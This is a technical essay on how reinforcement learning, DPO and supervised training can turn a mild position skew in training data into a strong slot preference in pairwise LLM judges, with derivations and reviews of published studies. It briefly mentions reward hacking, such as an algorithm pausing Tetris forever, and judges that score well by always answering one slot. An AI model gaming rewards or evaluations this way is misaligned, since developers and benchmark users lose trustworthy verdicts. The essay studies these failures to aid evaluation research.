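# How reinforcement learning can turn a position correlation in training data into a judge's main strategy

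## How a judge is trained by reinforcement learning, and where position enters

A judge is a language model that evaluates what other language models write. Developers use judges because people cannot read and grade model outputs at the scale that training and testing now require. In the pairwise format, the judge receives a question and two candidate responses and picks the better one. A pointwise judge sees one response at a time and gives it a score, say from 1 to 5. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes pairwise evaluation as the dominant format and lists two main uses for judges. A judge's preferences can supply the reward when developers train another model, and a judge can check several sampled answers to the same question and select among them once a model is in use. Benchmarks also rank models by judges' verdicts. A systematic error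 in the judge therefore affects both the models that learn from it and the benchmark rankings.

When a judge compares two responses, the prompt lists one first, in slot A, and the other second, in slot B. Swapping the responses does not change which one is better, so a sound judge should pick the same response in either slot. Many judges change their verdict when the order changes, which is called position bias. One hypothesis is that reinforcement learning can make this bias much worse. If the better response is in slot A slightly more often than in slot B across the training data, the trained judge may end up picking slot A nearly always.

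### From one prompt to one update

A training example needs two responses and a reliable label. Singh and colleagues start from questions with known answers, sample 20 responses per question from a model, mark each one right or wrong, and pair a right response with a wrong one. They train their judges by imitation and preference methods, but reinforcement learning can use the same pairs and labels directly.

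Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, set out the standard recipe for reinforcement learning. Each example consists of a prompt x, the responses y_A and y_B, and a gold label c*, which is A or B and records where the better response stands. The judge reads the prompt and the responses and produces a rollout: some reasoning about which criteria matter and how well each response meets them, then a verdict c. The reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the gold label:

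$$R = \mathbf{1}[c = c^*]$$

A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

Take a maths question whose correct solution stands in slot B. The training algorithm samples a group of rollouts for this one prompt, say G = 8. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ. Suppose six end in B and earn 1, while two end in A and earn 0. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Hong and colleagues give as an example of the dominant approach, turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

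$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean of the group's eight rewards, 0.75, and σ is their standard deviation, about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which Hong and colleagues use as their baseline, skips the division and leaves +0.25 and −0.75. The update then moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

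$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to rollout τ_i. The step pushes up the probability of the six correct rollouts and pushes down the probability of the two wrong ones. Implementations usually limit the size of the step, and many add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model.

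Hong and colleagues point out that every token in a rollout receives the same outcome-based credit. Because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, a rollout in which the judge chooses B after checking both solutions line by line gets +0.58, and so does one in which it chooses B out of habit.

The scheme also requires the rollouts in a group to give different answers. If all eight end in the same letter, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the pair contributes nothing to the update, even if all eight are wrong. If a judge's preference for slot A is strong enough that it picks A in every rollout, pairs whose better response is in slot B do not correct it.

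### How a slot comes to predict the label

In the maths question above, the update favours B because B is right. A correlation between position and correctness appears only across the whole dataset, and it depends on how someone assigned the responses to slots. The skew, q, is the share of training examples whose correct verdict is the more common one, so q is 0.55 if the better response is in slot A in 55% of the pairs. A script that always lists the correct response first gives q = 1. A script that tosses a fair coin for each pair puts the better response in slot A about half the time, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for 100 pairs and 0.5 points for 10,000. A 55/45 split could therefore easily be chance in a dataset of 100 pairs, but in one of 10,000 it means that something in the pipeline placed the responses unevenly.

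This link between slot and label is a spurious correlation because it exists in the training data but isn't part of the intended task. A judge that relies on it has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails once the correlation is gone. The simplest shortcut is to answer A every time. If the better response is in slot A in 55 of 100 pairs, a judge that always answers A is right 55 times. If the 100 pairs are evenly split, it is right 50 times.

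Both figures could belong to a weak judge that really reads the responses. A swap test tells the two apart: the evaluator shows each pair in both orders and checks whether the judge picks the same response. Singh and colleagues build their main metric on this test. Consistent accuracy counts a pair only if the judge finds the better response in both orders:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{V}(x) = V^*(x) \,\wedge\, \hat{V}(\bar{x}) = V^*(\bar{x})\big]$$

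Here P is the set of test pairs, V̂ is the judge's verdict, V* is the correct verdict, and x̄ is the pair x with its responses swapped. A judge that always picks A is right in one order and wrong in the other on every pair, so it scores zero.

| Judge | Accuracy, 55/45 data | Accuracy, even split | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 55% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
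| Right on 70% of pairs, whatever the order | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Consistent accuracy alone does not show how a judge chooses. Singh and colleagues measured it at about 26% to 41% in three models before any judge training (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B). A judge can score in that range by guessing, by choosing by slot on most pairs, or by preferring the worse response in both orders. It helps to compare consistent accuracy with the accuracy averaged over both orders. If c is the first and p the second, the judge is right in exactly one order on a share 2(p − c) of the pairs. Random guessing also produces a share of 50%, so an evaluator has to record which slot the judge picks when its verdict changes with the order.

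Amplification means that the trained judge favours a slot more strongly than its training labels did. If q was 0.55 in favour of slot A, a judge that picks slot A on 90% of evenly split pairs has amplified the bias. A judge that picks it on 52% still has a position bias, but has not amplified it.

### Slot preferences that exist before judge training

A trained judge's position bias can come from skewed labels or from the language model itself, which may have been biased toward one slot before it was trained to judge. Such earlier biases are common and often large.

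Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, built from five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each. They randomized the slots and compared each judge's accuracy when the preferred response was in slot A with its accuracy when it was in slot B. The two accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points for all ten judges. The favoured slot varied, with Qwen leaning towards A, for example, and Phi towards B. Mistral with a pairwise prompt was the most extreme, with 96.7% accuracy when the preferred response was in slot A and 26.5% when it was in slot B. On evenly split data, these rates mean that it picked slot A about 85% of the time and was right about 62% of the time. The same rates would give it about 90% accuracy on a test set with nine in ten of the better responses in slot A, even though its judgement would be no better.

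In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran the swap test on three models with pairs of text summaries from the SummEval dataset. They set the sampling temperature to zero to remove sampling noise, and they allowed ties. The percentages below are shares of the order-dependent cases, not of all pairs, and show the direction of the bias. The counts show how often order mattered on the same stream of pairs.

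| Judge | Order-dependent cases | Second slot both times | First slot both times | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 83.0% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 47.9% | 26.8% | 25.4% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 87.4% | 0.1% | 12.4% |

Claude-Haiku-4.5 had 908 order-dependent cases, and it chose the first slot both times in exactly one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer such cases and a much weaker position bias.

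Zhang and colleagues also fit a statistical model that separates content from order. For each pair of responses, A and B, θ measures how much better A is than B. For each judge, β measures how strongly the judge favours the first slot, and a negative value means it favours the second. The log-odds that the judge prefers A are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when A comes second. The estimates of β are −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (with a credible range that includes zero), −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. When the two responses are equally good, θ is zero, and the fitted odds in favour of the second slot are about 1.2 to 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 110 to 1 for Claude-Haiku-4.5.

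In this model, the more likely winner changes with the order whenever β is larger than θ in absolute size, so even a small position effect can decide between responses of nearly equal quality. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, report evidence for this from 15 untuned judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 evaluations. They found that the quality gap between responses strongly affects position bias, while text length matters little, and that verdicts are likely to depend on order when the responses are similar in quality. By repeating identical queries, they ruled out random variation as the explanation for capable judges. The preferred position varied, however, even for the same judge across different tasks, so a single measurement of a judge's position preference can't be used to correct its verdicts on every task.

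Shi and colleagues measure the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts, which is a weakness. They define the gap as the distance between a model's win rate and one half, and they count an order-dependent verdict as half a win. If half of the verdicts depend on order, the gap cannot exceed 0.25, however different the responses are. Some of the link between small gaps and strong bias therefore comes from how the gap is calculated. The direction of the effect is very likely right, but its size is less certain than the word "strongly" in the abstract suggests.

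Larger and newer models still show the problem. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested models on 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals, each made up of a proposal from a published machine learning paper and a copy with one planted flaw. The median edit changed only 2% of the text. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs and in just one order on roughly 46%. The strongest models in the test, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, reached 86–88% per order and 78–79% in both. Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, so models should do better on ordinary pairs.

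When Opus 4.6 judged a pair correctly in only one order, Ebadian and colleagues had a second language model check the reasoning it wrote for that order. In 92% of cases, the reasoning had found the planted flaw and correctly explained why it was a flaw. So a judge can have a large position bias and still read the responses. In some of the errors the paper quotes, a model treats a design choice as a warning sign in one order and defends the same choice in the other. The always-A judge is a useful limiting case, but a real judge may reach verdicts that depend on position through arguments that look like evaluation. The reward for a matching verdict then reinforces those arguments along with the chosen letter.

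This complicates any test of amplification. Suppose developers train the Mistral judge described above on labels with a skew of 0.55 towards slot A, and it still picks slot A 85% of the time afterwards. The judge meets the definition of amplification because it favours slot A more strongly than its labels did, even though training added nothing to its bias. To attribute the bias to the labels, an experimenter needs a measurement from before training and, ideally, a control run on evenly split data. Reversing the skew is the cleanest check. If slot B is now correct more often and the trained judge's preference moves to B, the labels are responsible.

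### The strong and the weak form of the claim

The strong claim is that reinforcement learning turns any mild correlation between slot and label into a nearly fixed rule. If so, a judge trained on a 55/45 split would pick the favoured slot almost regardless of content. A single sound experiment in which a judge trained on mildly skewed labels still follows the content would refute the claim.

The weak form claims only that this happens under certain conditions. It is useful only if those conditions are named before the results are in, because otherwise it would fit any outcome. The training loop suggests a few candidates: the judge often cannot tell from the content which response is better, it already leans towards the favoured slot, or it sees each pair in only one order.

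## Position shortcuts in supervised networks

Networks also learn to answer by position in supervised training, where each example comes with its correct answer and the algorithm raises the probability that the network gives that answer. The network samples no rollouts and receives no reward, so finding a position shortcut in a judge after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that reinforcement learning produced it.

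In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where location no longer predicted the label.

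A network could classify the training pictures correctly using any of at least three features: shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the training data shows which one the designers intended. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. A language model lacks this protection because it needs word order to process text.

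They distinguish two kinds of test data. If an experimenter splits one dataset at random into training and test data, both come from the same distribution, and the test data are called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Test data that differ systematically from the training data are called out of distribution, or o.o.d. In these terms, a shortcut works on i.i.d. test data and fails on o.o.d. data. A random tenth held back from a skewed judge dataset is i.i.d., so it cannot expose the always-A rule. A test set in which A and B are correct equally often is o.o.d. and can expose it.

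Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources. The dataset must contain a feature that predicts the label without being part of the task, and the network must learn to use that feature. Any feature that separates the classes can reduce the classification loss, and the network's architecture, training data, loss and optimizer all influence which one it uses. Cross-entropy, the usual supervised loss, tends to make networks stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and gradient descent is also biased towards simple functions. More data from the same source rarely helps, because it contains the same correlation.

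Geirhos and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning in connection with reward hacking, such as an algorithm that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, and with robots that fail outside the simulation they were trained in. They do not claim that reinforcement learning amplifies mild correlations. They use "bias amplification" only for systems that worsen human biases, in a passage about a hiring tool that favoured men.

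The star-and-moon network is also weak evidence about mild correlations of any kind, because location predicted its label perfectly and left no errors for training to correct. On a 55/45 split, the always-A rule is wrong on 45% of the training pairs, and those errors keep pushing the network towards a better rule. Geirhos and colleagues describe a closer match, a pneumonia detector that learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. The hospital was an imperfect predictor, but the network still relied on it and learned little about pneumonia.

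### Predictivity and availability

An imperfect shortcut has to compete with the intended feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that decide the outcome. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input. For a feature z whose sign points to one of two labels, y = +1 or −1, predictivity is

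$$\rho = \Pr\big(y = \text{sign}(z)\big)$$

They built artificial datasets with a core feature of predictivity 0.9 and a shortcut feature of equal or lower predictivity, then varied how available the shortcut was in two ways. Amplification made a feature more available by giving it a larger scale in the input. Nesting passed a feature through layers of random nonlinear transformations, and the more layers a network had to undo to recover the feature, the less available it was.

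The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut somewhat. Hermann and colleagues therefore computed how much the ideal classifier relied on it and counted only the excess as shortcut bias. When both features predicted the label equally well (a predictivity of 0.9), networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it predicted the label less well. Deeper networks had more of this bias, and linear models had little. Hermann and colleagues also proved, for two-layer networks and under some simplifying assumptions, that the bias is absent when the network is linear and present when it uses a common nonlinearity (ReLU).

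The same happened with ResNet-18, a standard image network. Each picture showed a circle and a square whose colours represented the two features. The network tended to rely on the larger object's colour, even when the smaller object's colour predicted the label better.

Hermann and colleagues did not study language models, but slot should be highly available to a language-model judge because its verdict is itself the name of a slot. The judge can exploit a skew towards A by raising the log-odds of answering A by the same amount every time, without extracting anything from the prompt. To use quality, it has to read two long responses and work out where they differ. Many language models also lean towards one slot before any judge training, so the update may only have to strengthen that tendency.

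Slot's low predictivity, however, is a reason to expect less reliance on it. At a skew of 0.55, slot has a predictivity of 0.55, compared with 0.85 or 0.9 for the shortcuts in the settings that Hermann and colleagues examine most closely. Their labels were also evenly balanced, so a constant answer gained nothing, whereas in a skewed judge dataset the constant answer is the shortcut. Their results make it plausible that a judge relies on slot more than it should, but they don't measure how much more. That probably depends on how well the judge can tell the responses apart, since a judge that can barely detect quality has little besides slot to rely on.

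### Answer position in question answering

Text models bear out the idea that position is easy to learn. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, worked with extractive question answering, where a model answers a question by marking a span of words in a passage. They compared three shortcuts:

- **Position:** take the answer from the first sentence.
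- **Word matching:** take it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- **Type matching:** if the question asks for a person, say, take the only person named in the passage.

Two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, were trained on examples where all three shortcuts led to the right answer, then tested on examples where only one did. A high score on examples where only position worked meant that the model had learned to use position. On both datasets, both models scored highest on these examples throughout training, and their scores on them rose steeply in the first few hundred steps.

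The models learned to use word matching and type matching as well as position. They did better on examples where only word matching or only type matching worked than on examples where no shortcut worked. RoBERTa did better than BERT on the examples with no working shortcut. The two have the same architecture, so Shinoda and colleagues conclude that a model's starting parameters affect how much it relies on shortcuts.

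To measure ease of learning, they trained models on data where only one shortcut worked and estimated the description length of the answers. This method trains a model on growing portions of the data and adds up its prediction errors on each new portion, so a model that learns quickly needs fewer bits.

| Dataset and model | Position | Word matching | Type matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, BERT | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.75 |
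| SQuAD 1.1, RoBERTa | 4.22 | 3.73 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions, BERT | 6.28 | 12.24 | 11.76 |
| NaturalQuestions, RoBERTa | 5.37 | 9.08 | 8.83 |

The figures are in thousands of bits and are comparable only within a dataset. Position takes the fewest bits in three of the four rows, by a wide margin on NaturalQuestions. In the fourth, RoBERTa on SQuAD, word matching takes slightly fewer.

In these experiments, choosing by position gave the right answer on every training example. In one further test, with BERT on SQuAD, Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of answers outside the first sentence. BERT did equally well on both kinds of example once that share reached 70%. This threshold does not carry over to judges. Because a passage has several sentences, having half of the answers in the first one is a heavy concentration, whereas having half of the correct answers in the first of a judge's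 two slots is an even split.

Shinoda and colleagues also studied multiple-choice questions, which look more like a judge's task, but did not test option position there. They compared two shortcuts: choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage and question, and choosing the option that contains a particular word common in correct options. The models learned the overlap shortcut first, and the single-word shortcut overtook it later. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a model needs hundreds of training steps to gather statistical evidence of a quirk in one dataset, while attention layers may be able to detect overlapping words from the start. If one slot is correct slightly more often than another, that is also a quirk of one dataset, so a judge might need many examples before it responds to the difference, even if the slot is easy to use.

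### Reversing the correlation in dense retrievers

Dense retrievers are search models that turn a query and each document into vectors and rank the documents by similarity to the query. They tend to miss relevant information when it comes late in a document. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) reversed a position correlation to test whether the models' preference would change with it.

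Yu and colleagues divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had GPT-4o-mini write queries that only one part could answer. They kept a query only if three separate ranking models all scored the intended part well above the other two. From these queries they built four training sets of about 41,000 examples each, matched for document length. The evidence was always at the beginning in one set, in the middle in another and at the end in a third, while the fourth mixed the three positions evenly. They trained eight language models, with 110 million to 1.1 billion parameters, on each set.

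In all eight models, retrieval worked best near the position that the training set had emphasized. The scores below are for one of them, Qwen3-0.6B, and measure the quality of the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Where the evidence stands | Trained on beginnings | Trained on ends |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest group of positions | 0.672 | 0.415 |
| Latest group of positions | 0.407 | 0.702 |

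Yu and colleagues measure position sensitivity with an index, 1 − min/max, computed over a model's scores at different positions. A model that does equally well at every position scores 0. The index was lowest for every model with even placement. It fell from 0.592 to 0.080 for GPT-2-medium, for example, and from 0.409 to 0.068 for Qwen3-0.6B. Across their tests, they report reductions of 56% to 87%, while average retrieval quality stayed about the same or improved.

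These percentages somewhat overstate the benefit of even placement, because Yu and colleagues compare it with the worst of the three skewed sets. For Longformer, even placement lowers the index by 57% relative to the worst set but by only 39% relative to the best (from 0.236 to 0.143). Some sensitivity remained in every model.

One of their analyses comes close to a swap test. They took existing pairs of queries and documents and moved the relevant passage to ten different places in the document, leaving everything else unchanged. In ModernBERT-base and Qwen3-0.6B, similarity to the query peaked with the passage in first place if the training data had relevant passages at the beginning, and in ninth place if it had them at the end. The difference in similarity between the best and worst places was about 0.021 after training with passages at the beginning. After training with passages spread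 evenly, it was 0.002 in ModernBERT-base and 0.006 in Qwen3-0.6B.

Before this training, half of the models slightly favoured the beginning of a document and the other half the end. Training on skewed data could override either tendency, although traces persisted in some models. One model acquired the bias even though it had no explicit encoding of word positions. Yu and colleagues explain these results as shortcut learning, in which the training loss rewards any feature that separates relevant from irrelevant documents, and position does this when relevant evidence is always in the same place. They present this as a hypothesis that fits the results and have not derived it from the training dynamics.

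The study shows that supervised training data alone can create a position bias and determine its direction. It does not test amplification, because every skewed set put the evidence in one position 100% of the time, and a model cannot favour a position more strongly than that. A set with the evidence in one position 55% or 60% of the time would have been more informative about judges. The beginning of a document is also not quite equivalent to a slot, because openings and endings differ in content as well as position.

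### How a fixed order hides the shortcut

The retrievers trained on beginnings had the highest average score of the four groups on three standard benchmarks, 0.393 against 0.345 for even training, so anyone who chose a retriever by its average score would have picked a position-biased one. Yu and colleagues found that the biased models scored higher on FEVER (0.491 to 0.357) and HotpotQA, where the evidence was concentrated near the beginning, but lower on SciFact (0.351 to 0.393), where it was more spread out.

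The same thing happened to an evaluator that compares two responses, which is the case closest to a judge. In *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained a small network of about 5 million parameters to read the internal states of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that passes its input through the same layers several times. The evaluator receives the states for two responses and returns a score, which is positive if it rates the first response higher. Kirin trained it on 50,000 pairs with human preferences and reported 95.2% accuracy on 8,552 test pairs, whereas reward models trained on the full dataset usually reach 72% to 75%.

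In every test pair, the preferred response came first. Kirin later reran the test in both orders and published an erratum in July 2026. Accuracy was 94.8% with the preferred response first and 19.5% with it second. To separate order from content, Kirin splits the score s into two parts:

$$o = \frac{s(a,b) + s(b,a)}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{s(a,b) - s(b,a)}{2}$$

The part o stays the same when the responses a and b change places, so it measures the pull of the first position. The part d changes sign, so it measures the preference for a over b. With d alone, the evaluator picks the right response in 63.9% of pairs. The part o averaged +1.26 and was typically about one and a half times as large as d.

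Kirin's figures also imply that the evaluator chose the first response in both orders on about 75% of pairs, the better response in both orders on 19.5%, and the worse response in both orders on 5%. Its consistent accuracy is therefore 19.5%, below the 25% expected from coin tosses, even though it had learned something about quality. Of the two corrected measures, consistent accuracy describes the verdicts a user would get, while the 63.9% reflects the information left once the offset is removed.

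The obvious explanation for the offset is a skew in the training data, and Kirin states in the erratum that the preferred response came first in training as well. This conflicts with the original description of the method. In that description, an earlier version of the evaluator saw only one order, gave every pair a score of about +13, and reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. Kirin then swapped the two responses at random half of the time, and the evaluator with 95.2% test accuracy came after this fix. Its training accuracy of 64% fits the original description. That figure makes sense if training mixed both orders, since the two accuracies in the rerun average 57%, and is hard to explain otherwise.

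The offset probably arose even though the labels favoured neither position. In the original paper, Kirin attributes it to a learned constant in the scoring function. Later checks rule out two other parts of the network, because changing how it pools information across words made almost no difference and removing a normalization step made the offset larger. None of this explains why training produced a constant that favours the first position. When order is random, an offset raises the loss on one order more than it lowers it on the other, so the loss is lowest with no offset. The measurements after each pass through the training data (epoch) suggest that the offset was an accident of optimization that further training corrected.

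| Epoch | Accuracy, preferred response first | Average of s(a,b) + s(b,a) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | +1.04 |
| 2 | 95.2% | +2.51 |
| 3 | 89.5% | +1.64 |
| 4 | 67.2% | −0.22 |
| 5 | 62.4% | −0.37 |

Kirin originally interpreted the drop in fixed-order accuracy after epoch 2 as overfitting. The table supports a simpler explanation, that this accuracy rises and falls with the offset. By epoch 5 little offset remained, and accuracy was 62.4%, close to the 63.9% that the epoch 2 evaluator achieves on content alone.

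A network can show a strong position preference after training even if the labels aren't skewed. Measuring the preference at several points in training would show whether it lasts.

Benchmarks for language-model judges have had the same flaw. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark in which the correct candidate came first in every pairwise item. They note that with that version, a judge that always answered A was indistinguishable from a perfect one.

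### Direct preference optimization

Some developers train judges with direct preference optimization (DPO), which lies between supervised training and reinforcement learning. It learns from pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, and samples no new outputs during training. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe how it comes to rely on spurious features. They analyse a simplified model that scores each output by a weighted sum of its features φ. Core features determine which output is better, and spurious ones, such as verbosity, merely correlate with the preference. DPO minimizes

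$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, \tilde\theta^{\top} \Delta\phi)\big]$$

where Δφ is the difference in features between the preferred and the rejected output, θ̃ is the change in the weights since the start of training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how closely the model is held to its starting point.

A spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. If preferred outputs have more of it on average, it predicts the winner directly. If it correlates with a core feature, it gains some of that feature's predictive power. Both effects come from the distribution of the training data, so they remain even with unlimited examples. Moya and colleagues take this result from their own earlier theoretical work. Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good outputs that differ in the spurious feature, with each output marked as the winner equally often.

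Moya and colleagues write about the style of responses and not about slots, but the first effect applies to a judge if the two outputs are its possible verdicts. Let the spurious feature be +½ for the verdict A and −½ for the verdict B. With a skew of 0.55 towards A, the average difference between the correct and the incorrect verdict is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Now take pairs on which the judge cannot tell from the content which response is better. The loss is then lowest when βθ̃ for the slot feature equals log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Because β multiplies the weight inside the loss, the weight itself has to be 0.20/β, and the odds of answering A become

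$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \text{odds}_{\text{before}} \times \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the judge starts without a preference and β is 1, it ends up answering A 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and it answers A on 88% of these pairs. When the pull towards the starting model is weak, training can therefore amplify a small skew into a large preference, even without rollouts. The calculation assumes that training reaches the minimum and that a verdict is a single choice with no reasoning before it, so a real judge may end up well short of 88%.

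### The comparison that a claim about reinforcement learning needs

These cases show that position shortcuts can arise without reinforcement learning. To establish that reinforcement learning amplifies a skew more than other training does, an experimenter has to train the same starting model on the same skewed pairs with each method and compare the option-A rates on evenly split data. The experimenter also has to train the starting model with each method on evenly split pairs, because otherwise an offset like the one in Kirin's evaluator could be mistaken for an effect of the skew.

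Ordinary cross-entropy training on the verdicts should leave a judge that cannot use the content at about 55%, as the next section derives, while DPO can take the same judge much further. A reinforcement learning result of 88% would therefore look like strong amplification compared with cross-entropy but unremarkable compared with DPO. Cross-entropy is the better baseline for testing whether a method exceeds the skew in its labels. DPO with the same pull towards the starting model as in reinforcement learning helps show whether sampling and rewarding rollouts adds anything.

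The skew must also be mild, such as 0.55 or 0.6, for supervised training and reinforcement learning to differ clearly. When every correct answer is A, as in a GRPO experiment on multiple-choice maths discussed later, supervised training should also produce a model that nearly always answers A. None of the supervised experiments above trained a two-slot judge on labels with a skew in the mild range.

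## What a judge trained on a 55/45 split should learn

Suppose developers train a pairwise judge on a large set of pairs in which the better response is in slot A 55% of the time. A simple model shows how strongly the judge should learn to favour slot A under different training objectives. The formulas and figures below are original calculations from this model, not measurements, unless a paper is named.

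### A judge that cannot read the responses

The first case is a judge that gets no information from the two responses, perhaps because they are too technical for it. It can only change how often it answers A, so a single number p, the probability of answering A, describes its behaviour on every pair. The skew q is 0.55.

Supervised training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

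which is lowest at p = q. The loss is 0.693 for a judge that tosses a fair coin, 0.688 at p = 0.55, and 2.08 at p = 0.99, where the judge gives the correct verdict a probability of only 1% on 45% of the pairs. The judge therefore ends up answering A as often as A is correct, which is called probability matching.

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict maximizes the expected reward

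$$J(p) = qp + (1-q)(1-p) = 0.45 + 0.10\,p$$

The expected reward is a straight line in p with slope 2q − 1 = 0.10, so it is highest at p = 1. It is 0.50 if the judge picks either answer with equal probability, 0.505 if it matches the label frequencies, and 0.55 if it always answers A. A wrong verdict gets the same reward whatever probability the judge gave it, so the objective doesn't discourage certainty. The same arithmetic applies when one verdict is more common than the other, as with the slight excess of correct steps for StepWiser, a judge of reasoning steps discussed later.

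The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the contrast with two versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Supervised training minimizes the forward version, which encourages a model to cover every peak of the target distribution, while reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse version, which lets the model settle on one peak. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that this intuition is unreliable for language models, because the target often has only one peak.

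The two-verdict case supports GX-Chen and colleagues' argument. A judge with one free number can match any target exactly, so both versions of the divergence have the same minimum. The results differ because the target is 55% in supervised training and 100% in reinforcement learning, or less if a penalty lowers it.

### How far a KL penalty holds the judge back

With a KL penalty of weight β and a starting probability p₀, the objective becomes

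$$J(p) - \beta\left[p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\text{logit}\,p = \text{logit}\,p_0 + \frac{2q-1}{\beta}$$

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of answering A. If the judge starts at p₀ = 0.5, it ends at 0.73 for β = 0.1, at 0.92 for β = 0.04, and within 0.0001 of 1 for β = 0.01. Matching the label frequencies would take a β of about 0.5.

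This is a special case of a general result given in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). The best distribution under a KL penalty is the starting distribution with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. The formula also holds for a judge that writes out its reasoning. Every rollout that ends in A gets an average reward of 0.55, whatever the reasoning, so the probabilities of these rollouts all grow by the same factor. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) note in a summary of their work that two outputs with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio. A judge that reaches A through many different arguments can therefore keep using the same mixture of arguments while it answers A nearly every time.

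A small skew can have a large effect because the odds of answering A grow exponentially with it. GX-Chen and colleagues give β = 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty that leaves effectively one solution. With that β, even a 51/49 split would multiply the odds of answering A by e²⁰, or about 500 million.

A judge trained with a KL penalty can still answer A almost every time. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that the best output's share gets arbitrarily close to 100% as the reward gap grows relative to β. Here, the judge answers A at least 99% of the time if β is below about 0.022. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse as long as the starting model gives every action some probability. That proof is correct, but it only guarantees that no probability reaches exactly zero, and a judge that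 answers B once in 20,000 pairs satisfies it.

The starting probability matters as much as the labels. Consider a judge that picks slot A 85% of the time before training, like the Mistral judge that Hossain and colleagues tested, but on pairs it cannot read at all:

| Labels | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% A | 94% | 99% |
| Evenly split | 85% | 85% |
| 55% B | 68% | 32% |

The figures are the shares of A verdicts after training. On evenly split labels, every value of p earns a reward of 0.5, so the reward in reinforcement learning does not move p, whereas cross-entropy training would move it to 50%. Balanced labels keep reinforcement learning from adding a position bias on unreadable pairs, but they do not remove an existing one. In the bottom row, the judge trained with β at 0.1 still prefers A, even though its labels favour B. An experimenter who reverses the skew as a test should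 therefore compare the two trained judges with each other and not expect each to favour the slot that its labels favoured.

### Preference collapse

A similar problem arises when developers train a model on human opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to score responses by studying which ones people chose, and the language model then learns to produce high-scoring responses. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider two responses, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. Even if the reward model captures this split exactly, a language model that maximizes the reward without a penalty will always give the majority's answer.

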